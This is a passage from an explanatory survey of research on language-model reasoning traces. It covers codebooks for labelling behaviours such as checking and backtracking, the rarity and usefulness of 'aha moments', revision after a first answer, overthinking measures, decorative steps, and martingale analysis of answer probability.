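Li and colleagues take their labels from the education researcher Alan Schoenfeld, who in the 1980s studied recordings of students thinking aloud as they solved mathematics problems. He divided the students' work into *episodes*. Li and colleagues use seven: Read, Analyze, Plan, Implement, Explore, Verify and Monitor. Monitor covers short remarks such as "Hmm" that mark a pause or a change of direction.

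The researchers split DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 38 problems from the SAT, an American college admission test, into 3,087 sentences. Two of them each labelled five solutions with a draft codebook and revised the definitions that had caused trouble. Three trained annotators then labelled the rest. The final codebook gives a definition, typical phrases and an example for each label, along with rulings on sentences that are easy to misjudge.

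GPT-4.1, the judge, matched the annotators' labels more often with the codebook than with only a brief instruction. Agreement rose from 60% to 68% for sentences, and from 44% to 74% for whole paragraphs, which had three possible labels.

Two labellers will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pieces the labellers agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-4.1, given the codebook and some examples, agreed with the annotators on 80.5% of a subset of the sentences. Chance agreement was about 17%, which gives a kappa of 0.76.

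Labels can be consistently biased even when kappa is high. In that subset, the annotators labelled about 20% of the sentences as Verify, while GPT-4.1 labelled 28%, about 40% more, mostly because it mislabelled analysis and calculation as checks. Labelling more traces would not correct this error, because it is always in the same direction.

### When "let me check" is not a check

Definitions of a behaviour differ between labelling schemes, so even a perfect judge's labels depend on the scheme it is given. In the invented example below, a model has to count the two-digit numbers divisible by both 4 and 6. It has mistakenly multiplied 4 by 6 and listed the multiples of 24. The table applies three schemes to the model's next four sentences.

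The first labelling scheme is the codebook just described. The second, from *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), builds on the four behaviours and labels a check separately from the change of direction that follows if the check fails. In the third, from *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) group sentences by their first three words. A sentence with no familiar opening takes the label of the one before it.

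| Sentence | Li and colleagues | *Apriel-Reasoner* | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let me check 36. | Verify | Verification | Initiating |
| Both 4 and 6 divide it, but it isn't on my list. | Verify | Verification | Initiating |
| Wait. | Monitor | No good fit | Backtracking |
| Using 24 was a mistake, so I'll list the multiples of 12 instead. | Plan | Backtracking | Backtracking |

Under Schoenfeld's scheme, two sentences count as checking and none as backtracking, because the scheme has no label for backtracking. Under Lee and colleagues' scheme, the text contains backtracking but no checking, because "let me check" counts as the start of a new operation, like "let me think". All three descriptions are reasonable, but a statement such as "this model checks its work twice as often" depends on which one the researcher used.

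Papers also differ in how they count behaviours and which ones they include. Gandhi and colleagues counted every distinct occurrence, while *Critique-GRPO* (2025) counts each behaviour at most once per response, so a trace with twenty checks scores the same as a trace with one. *AALC* (2025) replaces backward chaining with enumeration, which it considers more relevant to mathematics. Two papers that report on "cognitive behaviours" may therefore have measured different things.

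Some codebooks also contradict themselves. Li and colleagues define Analyze as involving no concrete calculation, but their list of rulings labels the calculation of a slope as Analyze. It also labels "Wait, 7/4 times 4 is 7" as Analyze instead of Verify, because the check is part of the working. Annotators can learn such rulings and apply them consistently, but a reader who sees only the label's name would not guess them.

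### What the main schemes found

**Schoenfeld's episodes.** A larger study, *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025), added an Answer label and used GPT-5 to label about 411,000 sentences from 15 models' attempts at 100 problems, most of olympiad difficulty. In reasoning-trained models, analysis and planning were most common early in the trace, calculation in the middle and checking towards the end.

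They then used the labels of 500 traces to predict which answers were correct. Moving from Explore to Monitor or Analyze was associated with correct answers, while moving directly from Explore to Verify was associated with wrong ones. Spending a large share of the trace on exploration was the strongest predictor of a wrong answer. However, the prediction did not adjust for problem difficulty. Hard problems probably cause both more exploration and more failures, so these results don't show that exploring is harmful.

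Frequent checking was not a simple sign of difficulty or skill either. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-32B spent about 11% of its tokens on Verify on the olympiad problems, but 56% on the school-level problems of GSM8K. DeepSeek-R1's share was slightly lower on GSM8K, at 8% compared with 10% on the olympiad problems.

**Categories drawn from the traces.** Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your thoughts tell who you are*, worried that a fixed list of behaviours would miss anything its designers did not expect. They showed a judge model two traces written by different models for the same question and asked it to describe how the reasoning differed. The judge then looked for those features in other traces, and a simple classifier used the features to predict which model had written each trace. Whenever the classifier failed, the judge proposed more features.

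For models that differed substantially in size, family or specialism, the predictions were right 80–100% of the time. In comparisons of Qwen3 models of different sizes, the method was 11.7% more accurate on average than a classifier based on Gandhi and colleagues' four behaviours, though on MATH-500 the four behaviours often did about as well. The method also found behaviours that a fixed list would miss, such as small models repeating themselves without making progress, or text-only models writing out a molecule's structure to "visualize" it. When Chen and colleagues aligned the reasoning style of smaller Qwen3 models with that of the largest, the smaller models' accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose by 3.3–5.7%, which suggests that at least some of the differences in reasoning style affect performance.

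**Operators and the size of a revision.** Lee and colleagues collected 44,662 traces from 12 models and sorted 5,464 common sentence openings into seven groups, which they call *operators*. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify 1,294 cases of backtracking on graduate-level science questions by how much each one changed. It classified 85.4% as *local*, meaning that the model that wrote the trace rechecked one fact or calculation and kept its method. Another 12.8% reopened part of the problem, and 1.6% were *global*, meaning that the model replaced its whole strategy.

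This is evidence against reading "Wait" as a sudden change of mind. The proportions come from science questions and a single judge model, so they may differ in mathematics. The result fits d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's finding that changes of strategy are rare.

**Conversation within a trace.** Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, looked for signs of dialogue. Their four labels cover asking and then answering a question, shifting perspective, setting perspectives in conflict, and reconciling them. Across 8,262 problems, DeepSeek-R1's traces were about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than those of DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model built on the same base. They were also about 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. These figures are adjusted for trace length, because a longer text has more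 room for any behaviour.

The studies tested their labels in different ways:

| Study | Who or what assigned the labels | Test of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, SAT problems | GPT-4.1 | Kappa of 0.76 with people |
| Li and colleagues, 15 models | GPT-5 | Kappa of 0.83 with people |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Labels identify the model 80–100% of the time when models differ substantially |
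| Lee and colleagues | Lookup of sentence openings | Judge models pick the same one of seven labels 70–76% of the time |
| Kim and colleagues, dialogue | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correlation of 0.63–0.86 with one person's counts |
| Kim and colleagues, Gandhi's four behaviours | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correlation with one person's counts: verification 0.98, backtracking 0.92, backward chaining 0.58, subgoal setting 0.56 |

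These scores are not comparable. Only the comparisons with people test whether a human reader would describe the text in the same way. Labels that identify a model could do so by picking up phrases the model uses often, and two judge models that agree may be making the same mistakes. The correlations in the last two rows also ignore any constant difference between the raters, so a judge that always counted two more checks than the person would still get a correlation of 1.

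The results are encouraging for verification and backtracking, which a judge model and a person count almost identically. These behaviours matter most in Gandhi and colleagues' scheme because they are the two that reinforcement learning strengthened when Llama was primed with all four. Counts of subgoals and backward chaining are less reliable. The test covered only 80 traces and used a stronger judge than the original study's GPT-4o-mini, so it supports the definitions more than the original counts.

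### What labels offer that resampling does not

The most obvious advantage of labelling is that it takes little computation, since it needs no rollouts. Lee and colleagues' software labelled their 44,662 traces in under two minutes. A judge model is slower, but it still only has to process each trace a few times. This makes it practical to track a model's behaviour throughout its training.

Labelling needs neither a model's weights nor the ability to restart it from a prefix, so it also works on closed models that show their traces. This advantage is limited in practice because it isn't always clear whether a company is showing full traces or summaries. Lee and colleagues included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and described its traces as raw. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) excluded the same model from *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* because, they say, its interface provides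 only summaries. If they are right, part of the ReasonOps comparison is between full traces and summaries.

Labelling only the visible part of a response can also mislead. In the 15-model study, Li and colleagues had only the final written solutions of OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. These contained little exploration or checking and closely resembled the output of models with no reasoning training. However, final solutions show how the models present their answers and provide little evidence of how they reached them.

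Labels identify the behaviour in a trace, which rollouts can't do however many are run. This helps show how a change in training has affected the mix of behaviours, which token counts alone can't reveal. Li and colleagues compared three methods of shortening the traces of a small reasoning-trained model. One, L1, cut the average trace from about 9,900 tokens to 2,400 and reduced the share spent on checking from 11% to 7%. Another left a longer trace of about 5,300 tokens but kept the share at 10%. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) applied the same labels to a newer method and found that the shorter traces kept nearly the same mix of episodes.

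Labels can also guide a model as it writes. Belkhiter and colleagues trained a small classifier to label each step as the model produced it. After a model first reached the correct answer, its steps tended to shift from restating the problem and recalling definitions to checking and concluding. Stopping when the labels showed this shift saved 20–50% of the tokens on standard benchmarks with little loss of accuracy. Many of the checks in a successful trace therefore come after the model has the answer, so their number is a poor indicator of how the model reached it.

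### Do the counts measure reasoning or style?

A word like "Wait" may be a verbal habit, because models can learn from text to sound careful without being careful.

Lee and colleagues used sentence openings and operators to identify which of 12 models had written a trace. They were right 80% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, and most often confused two models that were both trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Imitation can transfer the whole mix of behaviours. In Li and colleagues' 15-model study, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 spent 11% of its tokens on checking, compared with 10% for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger and stronger model.

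How often a model backtracks is also a poor indicator of its accuracy. Roytburg and colleagues had a judge count backtracking steps in traces from 12 models on mathematics, science and logic problems. Gemma 3 12B backtracked least and had the lowest accuracy, 49%, but QwQ-32B backtracked most and scored only 51%. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 81% and backtracked less than most.

Within a single problem, keyword counts carry some information about which attempts are correct. Lee and colleagues measured this as the chance that a score ranks a correct attempt above a wrong attempt at the same problem, where 50% is guessing. The number of "wait" openings reached 60% overall and 68% on AIME, but was no better than guessing on MATH-500. A small model that read the whole sequence of operators reached 70% overall and 80% on AIME, so the order of behaviours is more informative than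 the frequency of one word. But the attempts came from all 12 models, so the small model may have succeeded partly by recognising the writing of the stronger ones. Backtracking was more common in wrong attempts than in correct ones.

The opposing evidence comes from experiments that change the behaviour and observe the result. Gandhi and colleagues did this by priming, and Kim and colleagues did it by amplifying a feature inside an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The feature was active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". When they amplified it while the model played Countdown, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8% and the model made about six more checks per trace. Amplifying other features associated with conversation helped far less, so the gain did not come from conversational style in general.

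This is strong evidence that something linked to conversational surprise helps the model search, but weaker evidence that the behaviours themselves help. In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis, the four cognitive behaviours accounted for less than a quarter of the effect on accuracy. When they suppressed the feature instead, checking and backtracking became less common, yet accuracy fell only from 27.1% to 23.8%. Changing a model's internal state also affects more than its choice of words, so the experiment does not show that writing "Oh!" caused the improvement.

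Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of the text's form more directly by fine-tuning models on solutions to the same problems, written either as a conversation between several characters or as a monologue. They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning on Countdown. After 40 steps, the conversation version of Qwen scored about 38%, against 28% for the monologue version. For Llama, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. Both versions had seen correct answers, so the form of the text affected learning. A language model's style and reasoning are hard to separate completely, because every word it writes becomes part of the input for the next one.

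The counts become harder to interpret as training continues. Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" early in its training on Countdown. Later it tried one combination after another until it found the right one, without commenting on the failures. In Kim and colleagues' training run, shifts of perspective became more common until about step 160, then declined as the model needed fewer of them to reach an answer. A low count can therefore come from a model that never learned to check its work or from one that no longer needs to write out its checks.

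## The case that visible revisions rarely solve the problem

The "aha moments" in DeepSeek-R1's traces seem to show that a model can detect and correct a failing approach without outside help. Sceptics reply that these moments are rare, that traces containing them usually end in a wrong answer, and that most of what a model writes after its first answer only repeats that answer.

### A million traces

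D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested the claim on models they trained using the same reinforcement learning method as DeepSeek. They saved a copy of each model (a checkpoint) every 50 training steps, and each checkpoint attempted the same problems eight times at each of four temperatures. Qwen2.5-1.5B worked on MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle where you slide vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B worked only on MATH-500.

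Their definition of a reasoning shift requires both a phrase of reconsideration, such as "hold on", and a real change of plan, such as dropping a method or resolving a contradiction. A program searched for the phrases and labelled every trace without one as having no shift. GPT-4o judged the rest, and doubtful cases counted as no shift. The search seems to have missed little, since people who read 100 traces without such phrases found no shifts.

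The judge's reliability is less certain. Its labels agreed with the majority vote of human annotators with a kappa of 0.79, but on only 20 traces. GPT-4o differed from the majority on two of them, and a third disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.7. Pairs of annotators agreed much less, with an average kappa of 0.42, because shifts can be hard to identify. In one trace from the test, the model concludes that two numbers are both 210, notices that one has to be smaller than the other, and starts trying combinations of powers. GPT-4o called this a shift, but the model could equally be continuing the same muddled attempt.

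D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reserve the term "aha moment" for a stricter event, which belongs to a problem and a checkpoint instead of a single trace. Checkpoint k has an aha moment on a problem if three conditions hold:

1. At every earlier checkpoint, P(correct) < δ₁.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, P(shift) < δ₂.
3. At checkpoint k, P(correct | shift) − P(correct) > δ₃.

The thresholds δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ are adjustable, and a typical value is one in eight. The conditions are met when the model has so far nearly always failed the problem and seldom changed strategy on it, but its attempts that include a change of strategy now succeed more often than its attempts overall.

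One such event involved finding the minimum of 1/a + 1/b + 4/c + 16/d for positive numbers that add up to 1. In one attempt out of eight, the model got an infinite value, wrote "Instead", switched to the AM-GM inequality and got the correct answer, 64. The other seven attempts failed, so the success rate was 100% for attempts with a shift and 12.5% overall.

Fewer than 0.5% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's traces on mathematics involved events of this kind. The definition partly explains why they are so rare. A problem qualifies only if nearly every attempt at it failed at all earlier checkpoints, and training raised this model's accuracy on MATH-500 only from 31% to 35%, so few problems could qualify. But a single lucky attempt is enough to create an event. The broader count of reasoning shifts is more informative.

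Shifts appeared in 6.31% of all the traces. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on the same problems, and in all five models the traces with a shift were less accurate:

| Model, on MATH-500 | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
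| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

Shifts also did not become more helpful during training. The difference in accuracy stayed near zero or negative from the first checkpoints to the last.

### Why the headline gap is too large

The paper's most striking comparison is misleading because it combines all three tasks. Qwen2.5-1.5B's traces were right 2.57% of the time when they contained a shift and 16.44% of the time when they didn't. But the model changed strategy in 14.3% of its Rush Hour traces, far more often than in the other two tasks, so Rush Hour supplied about 83% of all the traces with a shift. Nearly all the Rush Hour traces were wrong, whether or not they contained a shift.

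Excluding Rush Hour, traces with a shift were right roughly 15% of the time, against 28% for traces without one. But in the crosswords, traces with a shift were right more often, 20% against 10%.

The gap on mathematics is real, but it too pools easy and hard problems. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro therefore ran regressions with *problem fixed effects*, which compare attempts at the same problem by giving each problem its own baseline. This reduced the gap on mathematics from 18 percentage points to 8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 38 to 8 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 18 to 5 for Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the raw gap arose because the models changed strategy more often on problems they usually failed. On the crosswords, the regression found no clear effect in either direction.

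A gap of 5 to 8 points on the same problem is still good evidence that a change of strategy does not usually signal success, but it is much weaker evidence that changing strategy does harm.

### Two figures for DeepSeek-R1

The results for DeepSeek-R1, the model that made aha moments famous, matter most but are also the least reliable. The main text of the paper puts R1's rate of shifts on MATH-500 at 0.00–0.25%, depending on temperature, but the appendix table it cites gives 4.70–5.17%. The higher figures are probably correct, because the table lists the number of shifts at each temperature, and these match the 5.0% reported elsewhere in the paper. The lower figures may be left over from an earlier draft.

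A bigger problem is that R1 solved only a little over half of MATH-500 in this test, whereas *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reported 96.4%. A likely reason is that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's mathematics prompt told the model to use at most 750 tokens, while R1 averaged about 2,700 on these problems in Chen and colleagues' test. GPT-4o was also given only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, or about 1,000 tokens, so it would have missed any later shift.

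The R1 figures are therefore weak evidence about how R1 normally reasons. The study's solid evidence comes from small models that write short traces, which leave the least room to try a second approach.

### Asking for a second look

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested whether a prompt could make reconsideration useful. After a model's first attempt, they queried it again with the same settings and added "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Of 320,000 pairs of attempts, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 went from right to wrong.

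They conclude that prompted reconsideration works where spontaneous shifts do not. Simply repeating the first attempt can't explain the whole gain, because a restart with the same prompt would on average be as accurate as the first pass. But any added text, whether or not it expresses doubt, changes the prompt and may change how the model approaches the problem. A second pass with a neutral request, such as "Please answer the question again", would control for this. The three other wordings they tried all suggested that the first attempt was wrong, so these tests did not separate the effect of doubt from the effect of being asked again.

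The gain was 15 points for the 20% of attempts in which the model had been most uncertain about its next tokens, compared with 6 points for the rest. This comparison is also weak because some of the uncertain attempts were just unlucky, so even a restart would probably have done better on the same problems.

The effect also depended on the model. The same prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 6 points but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 4.

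### What happens after the first answer

The sceptics have stronger evidence from reasoning-trained models that write traces of normal length. It concerns *late revision*, a change in the written answer or approach after a candidate answer has appeared. This differs from a late spike, which occurs in the potential rather than the text.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a language model read each trace line by line and mark every line that contained a candidate answer. A line counted if it gave the requested quantity or left only a trivial step, such as taking a remainder. People checked 426 of these candidates and accepted about 94%.

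A program then compared each candidate answer with the one before it. Suppose the correct answer is 15 and a trace contains the candidates 12, 12, 15 and 15. The second candidate confirms a wrong answer, the third corrects it, and the fourth confirms the right one. A change from 15 back to 12 would replace the right answer with a wrong one, and a change from 12 to 13 would replace one wrong answer with another.

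Kang and colleagues applied this method to eight reasoning-trained models on five mathematics benchmarks. More than 90% of the later candidate answers confirmed the previous one, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected it. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

These percentages make correction look rarer than it is, because a model can't correct an answer that is already right. It is fairer to ask how many of the wrong first answers disappear by the end of the trace. The last column below is calculated from the accuracy figures that Kang and colleagues report:

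| Model | Benchmark | First answer right | Final answer right | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | AIME 2024 | 89.6% | 90.0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | AIME 2025 | 85.8% | 86.2% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | MATH-500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% |

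On MATH-500, late revision removed two thirds of the errors, but on AIME, which has the hardest problems, it removed almost none. The MATH-500 figure may be somewhat too high, because some of the apparent corrections could be mistakes in identifying the first answer. Only 5–8% of the first answers there were wrong, and people found faults in about 6% of the candidates they checked.

The "first try" covers everything a model writes before its first candidate answer, including any approaches it abandons. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B wrote about 10,700 tokens before that answer and 3,700 after it. The results show that models seldom change a stated answer on hard problems, but not how often they change their approach before stating one.

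Kang and colleagues also trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. This saved 30% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. When a second small model predicted which problems would benefit from more reasoning, and those traces were allowed to continue to a third candidate, the method saved 24.5% of the tokens and accuracy was 81.8%. Losing this much accuracy to save tokens would be reasonable for many uses, but the loss shows that the text after the first answer contributes something.

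Their training experiments support the sceptics more clearly. They fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on traces that ended after one to six candidate answers, with the same number of training tokens in each set. Training on traces with six candidates gave an average accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on traces with one, but 3.75 points of this gain came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later revision. Reinforcement learning similarly improved the first answers of one 7-billion-parameter model by 7.7 points, while the contribution of later revision rose by only 0.1.

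Training on examples of correction did not teach models to correct themselves, either. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training traces that contained a successful correction from 0% to 100%, but the chance that a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one stayed at roughly 4–6%.

Gandhi and colleagues found that examples of checking and backtracking help a model learn. This finding can be reconciled with the sceptics' view, because such examples can improve a model's reasoning even if the checks it later writes seldom change its answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that longer traces expose the model to more ways of solving each problem.

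### Measures of overthinking

If most of the text after a model's first answer only confirms that answer, the model may be doing a lot of unnecessary work, which Chen and colleagues call *overthinking*. They divide a response into *solutions*, each containing an explicit answer, and use two measures of how much of the text was useful.

*Outcome efficiency* is the share of the tokens that the model had written when it first reached the correct answer, averaged over all problems:

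outcome efficiency = average of (tokens up to the first correct answer / all tokens)

A response with no correct answer scores zero. *Process efficiency* is the share of tokens in solutions that use a new strategy, whether or not they are correct:

process efficiency = average of (tokens in solutions with a new strategy / all tokens)

The paper's best-known example is the question "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" The reasoning-trained model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens, including one that converted the numbers to binary and one that used Roman numerals. The first solution was correct and took 39 tokens, so the outcome efficiency was 4.3%. GPT-4o sorted the solutions into seven strategies, which gave a process efficiency of 35.8%.

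The same pattern appeared in milder form on real benchmarks. On MATH-500, R1 wrote an average of 4.3 solutions per problem, with an outcome efficiency of 51% and a process efficiency of 66%. Across the models and benchmarks, the first solution was correct in more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview both wrote more solutions for the easier problems in MATH-500 than for the harder ones. Kang and colleagues found the same tendency when they compared MATH-500 with AIME.

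Outcome efficiency is a poor basis for comparing reasoning-trained models with others, because a model that writes only one solution gets a score equal to its accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model, therefore got an efficiency score of 75% on MATH-500 and looks more efficient than R1, although R1 solved more than 96% of the problems.

The measure also relies on hindsight. A model can't compare its answer with the correct one while it works, so a check can be sensible even if it changes nothing. Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3 are plainly too many, but solving a competition problem a second time may be a reasonable check.

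Other definitions of overthinking measure slightly different things. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) locates the earliest part of a trace that contains the model's final answer. This shows when the model first reached that answer, but doesn't capture any different answers that came before it. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) starts from the length of the text, which is easy to measure but doesn't show where the useful work ended.

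### Decorative steps

A model could also write a correct check and then ignore it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested for this by slightly changing the numbers in a step and seeing whether the model's answer changed. They cut the trace right after the step, added "The final result is", and measured the probability of the answer the model gave after its full trace.

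They did this twice for each step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The first test shows whether the model needs the step when everything before it is sound. The second shows whether the step can lead the model to its answer when the earlier text is unreliable. The *True-Thinking Score* is the average size of the two effects:

TTS = ½ (|effect with intact context| + |effect with altered context|)

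Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 90% to 88% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 30% to 20% when they are altered. The step's score is ½ (0.02 + 0.10) = 0.06. Zhao and colleagues call a step *decorative* if its score is at most 0.005.

By this measure, nearly 60% of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote on MATH were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps from a Nemotron3-Super-120B trace and asking for the answer again largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This is good evidence that the score identifies steps the model doesn't need once the trace is complete.

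Some of the decorative steps were checks. In one, the model verified a trigonometric identity, and corrupting the check made no difference to its answer. When earlier steps contained errors, models sometimes wrote the wrong answer even though a later check was correct. Adjusting the model's internal state to give the check more weight corrected the answer in at most about half of these cases, which suggests that the check contained information the model could have used but did not.

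But most decorative steps were ordinary calculations, so the finding is about written reasoning in general more than about aha moments. The score can also be misleadingly low in two cases. Because the model has to answer immediately after the step, a plan that only becomes useful ten steps later can score close to zero, whereas rollouts would capture its effect. The step also scores low if the model treats an altered number as a mistake and ignores it, even though this is good reasoning.

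These doubts are now part of the standard account. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of rebus puzzles for studying aha moments, cites work by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro and by Zhao and colleagues as reason not to assume that visible reflection helps.

### Do models revise because an attempt is already failing?

The main reply to the sceptics is that a model may change strategy because its attempt is going badly. Similarly, patients who receive intensive care die more often than those who don't, because they were sicker to begin with.

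An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times, and 80 of the attempts are going well and will succeed 90% of the time. The other 20 have gone wrong, and would succeed 10% of the time if the model carried on or 30% if it changed strategy. If the model changes strategy in exactly those 20 attempts, traces with a change of strategy succeed 30% of the time and traces without one succeed 90% of the time. Changing strategy appears to lower the success rate by 60 percentage points, although it triples the chance of success in the attempts where it occurs.

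Problem fixed effects don't remove this distortion, because all 100 attempts are at the same problem. So the remaining gap of 5 to 8 points in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's regressions could appear whether shifts help, hurt or do nothing. A better test would sample rollouts from the prefix just before a shift and compare those that change strategy with those that carry on.

Some evidence suggests that models revise when they are struggling with a problem. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) reports that reasoning-trained models switch approach more often on harder problems and in responses that turn out to be wrong. It attributes some of the failures to this switching, arguing that models abandon promising approaches too early, but the same counts would appear if failing attempts caused the switching.

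In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to predict which answer each of two large reasoning-trained models would eventually give. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses during which the probe's prediction shifted substantially. This suggests that visible revisions accompany real uncertainty and are not just a habit of style. However, the revisions did not consistently occur at the same points as the internal changes, and the questions tested general knowledge and science, not mathematics.

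D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's measure of uncertainty gives mixed evidence. On mathematics, traces in which Qwen2.5-1.5B was more uncertain about its next tokens contained fewer shifts, the opposite of what we would expect if the reply were right. But uncertainty about the next token differs from uncertainty about the answer, and they averaged token uncertainty over the whole response, including the text after the shift. Among the most uncertain fifth of traces, the raw gap in accuracy was only 7 points, compared with 23 for the rest, and the regression showed no clear effect of a shift. We would expect this if shifts are mostly a sign that an attempt is already going wrong.

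Kang and colleagues avoid much of the problem by comparing the first and final answers within the same trace. Across eight models and five benchmarks, the final answers were more accurate than the first in 35 of the 40 combinations, equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. So continuing to reason after stating an answer usually does slightly more good than harm.

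## Should progress towards the answer be steady?

Potential often falls partway through a trace, even when the trace ends in the correct answer. Bachmann and colleagues found that on AIME 2024, only 15% to 45% of correct traces, depending on the model, counted as monotone. Between 5% and 41% contained a tangent, a fall of at least 30 percentage points. This surprised them because they expected potential to rise smoothly, and they describe the erratic curves as "going against the theoretical result" they prove in the same paper. But that result concerns averages, and basic probability shows that falls are normal even in good reasoning. Chance error also causes some of the measured falls.

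### Why rises and falls balance

The potential of a prefix is the weighted average of the potentials that can follow it. If V is the potential now and V′ is the potential after the next step, then

E[V′] = V

where E is the average over the model's own random draws. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. The standard example is a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. If most of the possible next steps raise the potential a little, the others must lower it by enough to balance them.

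This is true of good and poor reasoners alike. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, prove it for any fixed way of continuing a trace, even when the model tends to reach a correct answer and then abandon it. A fall in potential is therefore not in itself a sign of poor reasoning. A better model starts with a higher potential, but its potential still goes up and down.

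The rule holds only if the same model produces the trace and the rollouts, with the same decoding settings and the same total token limit. Bachmann and colleagues met these conditions. If the limit applied only to new tokens, the potential would tend to drift upwards. The rule also fails if the experimenter selects the steps, as in the search for a trace in which every chunk helps.

### Why correct traces rise on average

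Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, and its next step is equally likely to raise this to 80% or lower it to 20%. In 100 attempts, the step raises the chance in 50, of which 40 succeed, and lowers it in the other 50, of which 10 succeed. The 50 correct traces therefore have an average potential of 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% after the step. That average is 18 points higher than before the step, but one in five correct traces contains a tangent, because its potential fell by 30 points.

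The general formula follows from the same reasoning. A step that leads to potential V′ is V′/V times as common among correct traces as among all traces, so

E[V′ | correct] = E[V′ × V′/V] = E[V′²]/V = V + Var(V′)/V

where Var(V′) is the variance of the next potential. In the example the variance is 0.09, and 0.5 + 0.09/0.5 = 0.68. Among wrong traces the average falls to V − Var(V′)/(1 − V), or 32%. The two groups together average 50%, as they must.

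A variance can't be negative, so the average potential of correct traces never falls. This is Bachmann and colleagues' Proposition 1, which they prove with Bayes' rule and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The formula above also gives the size of the rise, which is zero when the next step makes no difference, and large when the step matters a lot and the current potential is low.

The proposition concerns the average curve over all correct traces for a problem, so a single curve need not rise steadily. In the example, the proposition holds exactly even though a fifth of the correct traces lose 30 points. Only a fall in the average curve larger than chance would explain could contradict it, and even then a measurement fault would be the likely cause, such as using different settings for the trace and the rollouts.

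### How often should a correct trace fall by 30 points?

The beliefs of a perfectly rational person also form a martingale, and economists have used this to test whether people change their minds too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that if someone eventually learns the answer, the squared changes in their belief must on average add up to their initial uncertainty. For a potential that starts at V₀ and ends at 0 or 1,

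E[sum of squared changes] = V₀(1 − V₀)

Suppose two models each solve a problem half the time, so the potential starts at 50% and the total is 0.25. In the first model, the potential jumps once, to 0% or 100%, which accounts for the whole total, since 0.5² = 0.25. In the second, the potential moves in steps of 10 points. Each step adds only 0.01, so a trace takes 25 steps on average. The second model's correct traces contain 15 rises and 10 falls on average, and about 53% of them contain a tangent. None of the first model's correct traces do.

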